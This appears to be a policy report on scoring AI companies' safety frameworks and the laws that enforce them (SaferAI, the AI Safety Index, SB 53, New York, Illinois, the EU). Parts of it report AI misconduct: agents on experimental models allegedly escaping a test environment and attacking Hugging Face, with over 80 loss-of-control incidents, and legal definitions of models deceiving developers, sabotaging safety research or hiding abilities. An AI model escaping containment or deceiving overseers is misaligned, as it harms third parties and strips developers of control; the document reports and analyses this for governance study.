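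### SaferAI's scores

Criteria for judging safety frameworks are almost as new as the frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with a framework and found only one earlier source that proposed criteria for grading frameworks. The most detailed scoring since then comes from SaferAI, the French AI risk management nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their study. It published ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even companies that advertise their concern for safety fell far short of strong risk management.

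The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process, and each area counts for a quarter of the total. A framework scores 0 on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10 for a bare acknowledgement, then 25, 50, 75 or 90 as the detail increases, and 100 for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores.

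| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% |
| Nvidia, xAI | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

These scores are for the frameworks as they stood in 2025. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Stelling and colleagues deliberately used a standard that no AI company meets, so a score of 34 percent is less bad than it sounds. A fairer benchmark combines the best commitment that any of the twelve companies has already made on each criterion. A company that matched it would score 51 percent, nearly three times the median of 18. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20 percent and the best existing commitments would earn 75. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal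 auditors for decades, so the immaturity of AI science doesn't explain why an AI company lacks them.

The 51 percent total is probably too low. Its weakest component is risk analysis, at 28 percent (the study's text gives 30 percent in one place), which is the same as OpenAI's own score in that area. The best combined score across all companies must be higher, because G42 scored 90 on one risk analysis criterion, security thresholds, where OpenAI scored 10. Each point missing from risk analysis lowers the total by a quarter of a point.

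Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a bigger limitation of their study. They score whether a commitment is present and how fully the company describes it, but not how good it is. A company could score well by setting a precise danger threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. In the terms used for laws and treaties, the scores measure specificity much better than stringency. They are also based only on the text of the frameworks, so a careful company with a sparse document scores below one that ignores its own detailed document.

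This partly explains why Meta ranks just above Google DeepMind here, while other assessments that also consider research and test reports rank Google DeepMind well ahead. G42's third place also calls for caution, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for every score so that readers can check them.

### What OpenAI's framework obliges it to do

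Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They adapted a method for studying how objects shape what people do with them. For instance, a speed bump discourages fast driving, and a locked gate refuses entry. Similarly, a policy can demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action, and only demands and refusals cannot be circumvented.

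Researchers found no demands in OpenAI's framework. It requests tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Of the 24 categories in a standard list of AI risks, it requests some testing in three and some research in three more, and leaves the other 18 optional. This comparison is a little unfair because the list includes risks such as discrimination and false information, which OpenAI tests for outside this framework.

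At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, can accept or reject the recommendations. The chief executive can also decide without consulting the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board "may reverse a decision".

Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI 90 percent for that last power, one of their highest scores, while Coggins and colleagues class it as only a request because nothing forces the board to act. Both ratings are reasonable, since the first measures whether the power exists and the second measures whether the board has to use it. Predicting whether OpenAI would stop a dangerous release requires knowing both that the board can stop it and that the framework doesn't specify when it must.

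The conclusion in the study's title is less informative than it looks, because Coggins and colleagues base it partly on the fact that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file". By that test no voluntary policy could demand anything, so the method could not rank a strict policy above a lax one. They also read OpenAI's removal of the labels "low" and "medium" as encouragement to release models with medium-level dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it removed the labels because those levels had played no operational role, which sounds more like permitting such releases than encouraging them.

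### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in the Summer 2026 edition of its index. It uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute took its indicators for the safety frameworks domain from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, so the two organizations' ratings of a framework are not independent.

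The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and from a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. The experts had a description of each grade but no fixed weights for the indicators, so one could treat external testing as decisive while another gave it little weight. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the results across the six domains.

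| Company | Score (A+ is 4.3, F is 0) | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences because the institute evidently rounds down. A C+ is worth 2.3, which OpenAI missed by 0.02, though the index's text gives it a C+ in one place. A D- is worth 0.7, and xAI failed because it missed that by 0.05. With seven reviewers using their own weights, gaps that small aren't meaningful. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is much less likely to be due to chance.

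Some indicators record little more than a signature. One is whether the company signed the EU's code of practice, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Both belong to the domain on information sharing, which has ten indicators. If the reviewers weighted them all equally, the two would make up

2/10 × 1/6 ≈ 3 percent

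of the overall score. Signatures also affect the domain on frameworks. The four companies that have published no framework got some credit there for signing pledges, though one reviewer dismissed the pledges as generic. This is a volume count inside an index that otherwise tries to judge substance, but a small one.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges several limits to its grades. As with the White House scores, reviewers often can't tell a company that does little from one that discloses little, and the institute has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose too little. The grades are less consistent because reviewers use their own judgement. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how far the reviewers agreed.

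Critics have also questioned the sponsor. Axios pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The institute's website, where Cumming (2025) announced the previous edition in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, lists the superintelligence statement among the institute's projects and advertises a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. A company can therefore gain credit in the index by endorsing a statement that the index's publisher promotes. It can also gain credit by answering the publisher's survey.

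These criticisms are fair, but they seem to weaken the index's grades more than its comparisons between companies. A panel very worried about catastrophe would probably mark every company down, so a C+ is weak evidence that Anthropic's practices are mediocre by a neutral standard. It is less obvious why such a panel would favour Anthropic over Meta. The index also publishes the evidence its reviewers saw, so sceptics can regrade it.

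### How four companies changed their promises to pause

The most serious promise in a framework is to withhold a model, or halt its development, if the company can't make it safe. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for retreating from such promises.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025: "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | February 2026: sets out what the whole industry should do, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
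| OpenAI | December 2023: release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is medium or lower | April 2025: may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if a rival releases a highly dangerous model |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put deployment or development on hold if safeguards aren't ready | September 2025: may justify a release by how little risk it adds to what rivals have already created |
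| Meta | February 2025: stop development if safeguards fail for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | By June 2026: has "backslid", in the index's account |

The evidence for Meta is the weakest because the index's findings include the verdict but not the wording that changed. Google DeepMind's case depends on how strictly one reads its framework. METR found that the September 2025 version included conditions for halting both deployment and development, but according to the index, the company has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. A yes-or-no check for a halting clause will miss a new exception elsewhere in the document that makes the clause easier to avoid.

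Anthropic's change is the best documented. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that a rival was building equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, in which case it "might decide to lower" its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reverses the default, committing the company to keep to the stricter industry-wide standard when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The two policies give different results whenever Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which will be most of the time.

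OpenAI can use its exception only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". That last condition prevents a race in which each company undercuts the other, at least if both have the same rule. But it ties OpenAI's minimum to the safeguards of whichever rival releases a dangerous model with weaker protection. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 10 on some scale and a careless rival's rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still satisfy that condition, leaving its own judgement about overall risk as the only limit.

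### Does it help if one company pauses alone?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

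Pausing alone reduces risk only if it removes more risk than it shifts elsewhere. Suppose, as an invented example, that a careful company's models add 2 chances in 1,000 of a catastrophe each year and its rivals' models add 6, for a total of 8. If the careful company pauses, its 2 disappears, but it may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. The total falls to 7 if those losses raise the rivals' contribution to 7, but rises to 9 if they raise it to 9. Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of the new policy, doesn't estimate how much risk a pause would remove or how much it would shift.

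Anthropic gives further reasons in the announcement. It had expected its capability thresholds to be clear, but its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and this did not prove that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models came out before such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly. Some of the safeguards that the old policy would have required at higher levels may be impossible for one company to implement alone, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". The company could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

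The reviewers respond that a company's promises also affect its rivals. One of them wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the index concludes that when every company may relax its commitments because others have, all of them have an incentive to do so. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the seven reviewers, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates the written policies, none of which contains such a plan, though several now leave room for it.

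Anthropic's account supports part of the reviewers' case. The company lists among the successes of its 2023 policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. If a strong promise from Anthropic led its rivals to promise more, a weaker one could lead them to promise less, and the calculation should include that effect too. In the invented example, the pause would look better if it led even one rival to add safeguards. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and most of the frameworks that followed Anthropic's also had other causes, including the Seoul pledge.

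GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, thinks in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises the company would not follow in practice, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The first point matters for measurement because if Anthropic would have abandoned the old promise as soon as it became burdensome, the promise would never have constrained the decision that mattered most, and deleting it reduced the company's score by more than it reduced the actual constraint.

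The old policy had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic reports that it developed better filters for dangerous content to meet its standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, and it put these safeguards into use in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it describes a change in practice, not just compliance.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three positions were conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that each could verify. No company offered to stop first, and the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would judge when those conditions had been met.

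### Scoring a revision log

Durability can be an indicator. According to METR, all twelve frameworks explain how the company will update them, so changes are expected and are not breaches. The useful information is whether each change strengthens or weakens the framework, and when the company makes it.

A revision log would have one row for every change to a commitment. A coder would mark whether the change tightens the commitment, loosens it or only clarifies it, and whether the company made it before or after its models came near the threshold concerned. Here are some of the changes described above, with a few others, coded this way:

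| Change | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: may lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model | Loosens | One level away: OpenAI had rated its o1 model "medium" for biological and chemical risk |
| xAI, August 2025: drops specific capability thresholds that were in its February draft | Loosens | After: Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks |
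| Google DeepMind, September 2025: threshold for speeding up AI research loses its example of a doubling | Loosens | Not known |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: adds harmful manipulation to the risks it covers | Tightens | Not known |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no longer promises to pause regardless of rivals | Loosens | Near |
| Anthropic, February 2026: must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months | Tightens | Near |

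xAI's change is the most suspicious, because a company that removes a limit just after exceeding it has avoided the limit's only real test. Anthropic's timing is harder to code. It presents the revision as coming before its models reached the higher levels, but also reports that their capabilities had clearly approached some of its thresholds. A coder needs a rule for what counts as near, written before looking at the cases. One candidate is the first date on which the company's own test report can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

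It is not always clear whether a revision strengthens or weakens a framework. OpenAI describes its removal of the labels "low" and "medium" as a clarification, while Coggins and colleagues consider it a loosening. Two people therefore need to code each change in a revision log, as with other strength scores, preferably without knowing which company made it. They also need to compare the full texts, because existing lists of changes may be incomplete. Stelling and colleagues list five changes in Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision, all of which weaken the framework, but they were looking for lowered scores, and their list omits the new coverage of manipulation.

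It would be a mistake to add up the rows, since a new reporting duty doesn't make up for a lost promise to pause. A better summary counts only the promises that events have tested:

durability = promises the company applied at full strength ÷ promises whose threshold a model came near.

Suppose a company makes twelve promises and loosens three of them over two years. Nine of the twelve, or 75 percent, survive. But if its models came near the thresholds for only four of the promises, and the three it loosened were among them, only one of those four survived, and its durability is 25 percent. The other eight had not yet become hard to keep, so their survival shows almost nothing about how long they would last.

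A low figure would not prove bad faith. Companies learn most about a danger when their models approach it, so some honest corrections will come just when a company has most to gain from a weaker rule. Published reasons help outsiders distinguish these corrections from self-serving changes. Anthropic explained its 2026 change at length and keeps a dated list of versions, while Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes by xAI and Google DeepMind. The coder should still record a well-explained loosening as a loosening and put the explanation in a separate column.

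The first version of Anthropic's policy lasted almost thirteen months, the second about five months, and the third about six weeks. Version 2.2 lasted nine months and earned the highest score in Stelling and colleagues' study, but Anthropic has since replaced it.

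## What changes when a pledge becomes a legal duty?

No statute required Anthropic to keep version 2.2 of its policy, or to have a policy at all. California changed this on 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The state can now seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in 2027, and the European Union imposes separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

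| | Who has the main duties | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | January 2027 |
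| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| EU, AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

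### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, security for unreleased model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

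Some duties in SB 53 carry no penalty. Companies that train a frontier model but earn less than $500 million must, like large developers, publish a report with each release and report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. A coder who classified the duties by their verbs would miss this difference, because the law uses "shall" for both groups.

SB 53's computing threshold leaves out some companies that made pledges. Schwab and colleagues note that, according to published estimates, neither Mistral nor Cohere had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations by July 2026. The law therefore doesn't require Mistral to publish the framework it promised at Seoul.

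Legislators weakened SB 53 before it passed. According to a California Assembly analysis, they dropped its audits, raised its revenue threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to write rules. Audits have since reappeared in Illinois, and rulemaking in New York.

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they bring the act much closer to California's. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million, where the original act allowed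 $10 million, and the cap on later violations is $3 million instead of $30 million. The law firm Davis Polk says a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and share enforcement with the Attorney General.

The cut might even raise a tally of AI laws, since the amendment was a bill of its own.

Illinois went further than the other two states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it is the first of the three laws to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, dates the signature to 7 July. According to a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, the auditor checks compliance with the law, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Developers will have 72 hours to report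 a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

But most of these duties have not yet taken effect. As of December 2026, three states have frontier safety laws, and only California's is in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois disclosure statement and whistleblower protections start in 2027, and the framework and audit duties start in 2028.

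### How a law binds a company to its own words

SB 53 makes a company's own framework a legal duty by requiring the company to "comply with" it, and the law's penalty clause lists failure to do so as a violation. The company, rather than the legislature, decides how many weeks of testing are enough and which capabilities are too dangerous, and the state can enforce those decisions. This is useful in a field where a test written into a statute could be obsolete within a year, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less.

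When a pledge becomes a legal duty, a specific promise can expose a developer to more legal risk than a vague one. Suppose one developer promises four weeks of outside testing before every release, and another promises to use outside testers "where appropriate". Both pledges cover outside assessment. If each developer releases ten models in a year, the first risks up to $3 million in penalties for cutting the testing short on three of them, while the second could skip outside testing for all ten and argue that it was never appropriate.

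The penalty is small, though. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.01 percent for one with $10 billion. Under the EU's rules, the larger company would risk a fine of 3 percent, or $300 million, and California would have to prove 300 violations to fine it as much. A fine as small as California's gives a developer little reason either to keep an expensive promise or to delete it. If California raised only the fine, developers would probably comply better but write vaguer frameworks.

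A law can set minimum requirements so that a company can't reduce its duties by writing less in its own framework. The EU AI Act does this in general terms. A provider of a model with systemic risk must test it adversarially, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents, whatever the provider's own framework contains. SB 53 mostly requires a developer to describe "how" it approaches each topic, and a developer can meet that requirement by accurately describing a weak approach.

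Two other features of SB 53 make the duty easier to escape. First, a developer has 30 days to publish a changed framework. Read literally, this could let it loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish the looser rule four weeks later. Until then, outsiders would be checking the release against the old rule. Second, the statute doesn't seem to stop a company from keeping two documents, a short framework for the state and a more ambitious voluntary policy that it can break without penalty. Anyone tracking compliance therefore has to find out which document the company treats as its statutory framework.

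### Have companies written less?

There is little evidence so far that SB 53 has caused companies to weaken their frameworks. OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all loosened their promises in 2025, before the law took effect. They may have anticipated the law, but they also faced competition, which is the reason given in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's new exceptions. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and that timing fits better with the law having prompted the change. But the same revision added a duty to publish regular risk reports, which would be odd if Anthropic mainly wanted fewer promises to break.

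The evidence that deadlines produce fuller frameworks is a bit stronger, but it rests heavily on one company. xAI released a placeholder draft in the month of the Seoul deadline and a fuller version soon after the EU published the code whose safety chapter xAI signed. The fuller version dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds, so a deadline can evidently lead a company to write a longer framework that commits it to less.

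SB 53 changed little about whether most large developers publish a framework, since they already had one. In its findings, the legislature complained that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. For large developers that already had a framework, the law added the possibility of a penalty, which depends on whether anyone enforces the law.

### A disputed release

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the company's framework calls for special safeguards against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding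 its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI had set out its interpretation of the framework in the safety report released with the model.

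The Midas Project replied that OpenAI admits it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him.

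The second answer seems stronger. A rule has not constrained a company that wrote it, found it ambiguous and settled the ambiguity in its own favour on release day. It is harder to say whether the company broke the law. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but has no such excuse for failing to follow the framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework meant. As far as the public record shows, nobody has asked a court to do so. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

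Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can adopt any safety plan and change it as needed, so long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

### California sues under older laws

California did sue OpenAI nine months later, over a much more serious incident. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number of agents allegedly involved at about 700.

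California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later, and had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

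The head of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. A passage quoted in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) likewise says the case seeks to enforce consumer protection law and end a public nuisance. The case might still involve a breach of SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

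The definitions in SB 53 help to explain why older laws were more useful. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to model weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
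- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A website attack that hurts nobody is therefore not reportable as a loss of control, however many agents take part. It might qualify under the last heading if the agents deceived OpenAI. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's act that found related gaps, such as no duty to report near misses and no way to combine connected incidents that each fall below the threshold. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. That summary could list very few incidents for a year in which, by the state's account, one company lost control of its agents over 80 times.

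The remedies also differ. Rijo reports that Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, which would come to $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counted once. Courts can also count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled, so the real figure could be much larger. Under SB 53, 80 violations could cost up to $80 million. But Bonta is also asking for court orders on how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties.

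Getting information has been the hardest part. Bonta's office says in the complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company is accused of obstructing the investigation. But the figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself, so the investigation has produced information that no voluntary report had.

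The lawsuit may also have changed what OpenAI does. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) notes that on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. The timing suggests a connection, though the Hugging Face attack had also given OpenAI reason to want better monitoring.

Lansing compares the case with that of Waymo, the driverless car company, in the same month. After a series of traffic violations, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways with immediate effect. Four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Attorney General had filed a complaint but had not obtained an order. Both offices take safety equally seriously, but the department regulates the product and can stop it, while the Attorney General has to persuade a judge.

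### Europe's powers on paper

The European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose AI model, evaluate the model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. On paper, these are by far the strongest enforcement powers in the four laws.

The Commission has been able to use these powers only since August 2026, a year after the duties began. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A count of fines at the end of 2026 would therefore mostly reflect how recently the powers began. Requests for information are a better early sign, since a regulator normally has to ask questions before it can impose a penalty, but they are often confidential.

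The EU also may not enforce the act firmly. Schwab and colleagues discuss the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that the act's implementation has slipped repeatedly and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The EU has postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, which were due to apply from August 2026. Those duties are separate from the ones on general-purpose models, so the delay doesn't release any frontier developer from testing its models. But the delay, like that of Colorado's AI act, shows that lawmakers can postpone an enacted duty even when it has a fixed date.

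Researchers disagree about how much EU duties would change a model, even with strict enforcement. In one account that Schwab and colleagues summarise, a developer can train one model for the whole world and supply thorough documentation only in Europe, because documentation costs much less than training. In another, the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and separate versions for each market would cost so much that the code becomes a global standard for its signatories. The second account is more plausible for safeguards built into a model than for reports about it.

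### The order that suspended Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a general export-control power, rather than an AI safety law, to order the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a frontier model made by Anthropic. The order was a large and visible constraint as defined here, because Anthropic would otherwise have offered the model. No pledge, framework or state law described above has affected a release so directly.

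None of the main measures was designed to capture the order. Stanford HAI's count of national laws covers bills passed by a legislature, and Congress passed nothing. Its count of federal regulations would include the order only if the Federal Register published it with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the text. Schwab and colleagues exclude both the United States and national security measures. An evaluator using Prabhakar and colleagues' rubric could add the order to the American portfolio afterwards, but it would not get the top score for legal force, which requires broad legislation. Trackers of company promises had nothing to record, since Anthropic had not broken one.

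Even a measure that registered the order would have done so too late. In May 2026, it would have been useful to know that the department could stop a frontier model, but reading every AI-specific text in the country would not have revealed that.

Much of the law that binds AI developers was written about other subjects, and not only in the United States. In the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues covered, three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI at all, and four in five of the bodies involved have mandates older than the technology. California's case against OpenAI fits the same pattern.

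An index can't just count all such laws, because every country has rules on fraud, nuisance and exports, and including them would give higher scores to countries with more laws. A better approach is to ask, for a given developer, whether any official could stop a release next week, under what power, and how long it would take. In the United States in early 2026, an official could have done so through export controls. A researcher would have needed a lawyer to establish this, since a keyword search would not have been enough.

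A general power to halt a model isn't enough for good governance, because officials can use it against a safe model or fail to use it against a dangerous one. Developers also can't prepare for it if nobody has said what would satisfy the officials. AI-specific rules make it clearer to companies in advance what they have to do. A record of halting orders should therefore include the stated reason, the evidence, and what the developer had to do to get the order lifted.

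### Indicators of enforceability

These cases suggest five things to measure, none of which requires counting documents. California provides a worked example:

| Indicator | What to record | California, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | What officials can demand and how much of it they receive | Risk summaries and incident reports under SB 53; subpoenas that OpenAI allegedly stonewalled |
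| Power to halt | Whether any official can stop a test or release under any law, and how many days it takes | No such power in SB 53; a court order sought under older laws |
| Penalty relative to revenue | Maximum for one violation divided by annual revenue | 0.2% or less |
| Expert staff | Technical posts filled, and the budget for them | Plans for an AI expert and "investigative technologists" |
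| Actions taken | Requests, investigations, lawsuits, penalties and orders, with dates | An investigation, subpoenas and a lawsuit against OpenAI |

The entry on staff comes from *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025), which reported the Attorney General's hiring plans in November 2025. A hiring plan is also a promise, so the indicator should count the people employed. Budgets are easier to check. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5, so there should be a public figure for what the state spends on it.

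Access to information and the power to act on it matter most, because the others depend on them. A fine of 3 percent of turnover deters nobody if the regulator can't find out what happened. A regulator with full access but no power to act is in the same position as most of the evaluation bodies Schwab and colleagues studied. These two should not be averaged with the rest, because strength elsewhere can't make up for lacking either one, just as detail in a guideline can't make up for having no legal force.

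The number of actions is the hardest to interpret. A regulator that has never fined anyone may have obedient companies or may not be looking. Dividing by the number of credible public allegations helps a little:

resolution rate = allegations that the regulator publicly settled, either way ÷ credible allegations made.

A finding that the company did nothing wrong counts as a resolution, so the measure doesn't favor punishment. The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex would count as unresolved because, ten months after the model's release, the public still doesn't know whether the Attorney General thinks OpenAI followed its framework.

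## Have counts or strength scores predicted results in other fields?

California's law on frontier AI has been in force for less than a year, which is too short a time to show whether developers under stricter rules cause less harm. Researchers in older fields have had decades of rules and results to compare. They have tested whether counts of laws predict carbon emissions, whether membership of a voluntary scheme predicts toxic pollution, whether treaty ratifications predict torture, and whether staff surveys predict injuries. The best evidence that counts predict results comes from climate policy.

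### What each climate law did

Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, used a database that tries to list every national climate law. They counted the 1,092 laws meant to cut emissions in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016, giving each law the same weight. They then used a regression, which estimates how two quantities move together while holding others constant, to compare each country's number of laws with its emissions per unit of GDP.

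Each new climate law was associated with a 0.78 percent fall in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP during its first three years, and a 1.79 percent fall after that. Added up across countries, these effects imply that climate laws cut global carbon dioxide emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes, to about 15 percent below what they would otherwise have been.

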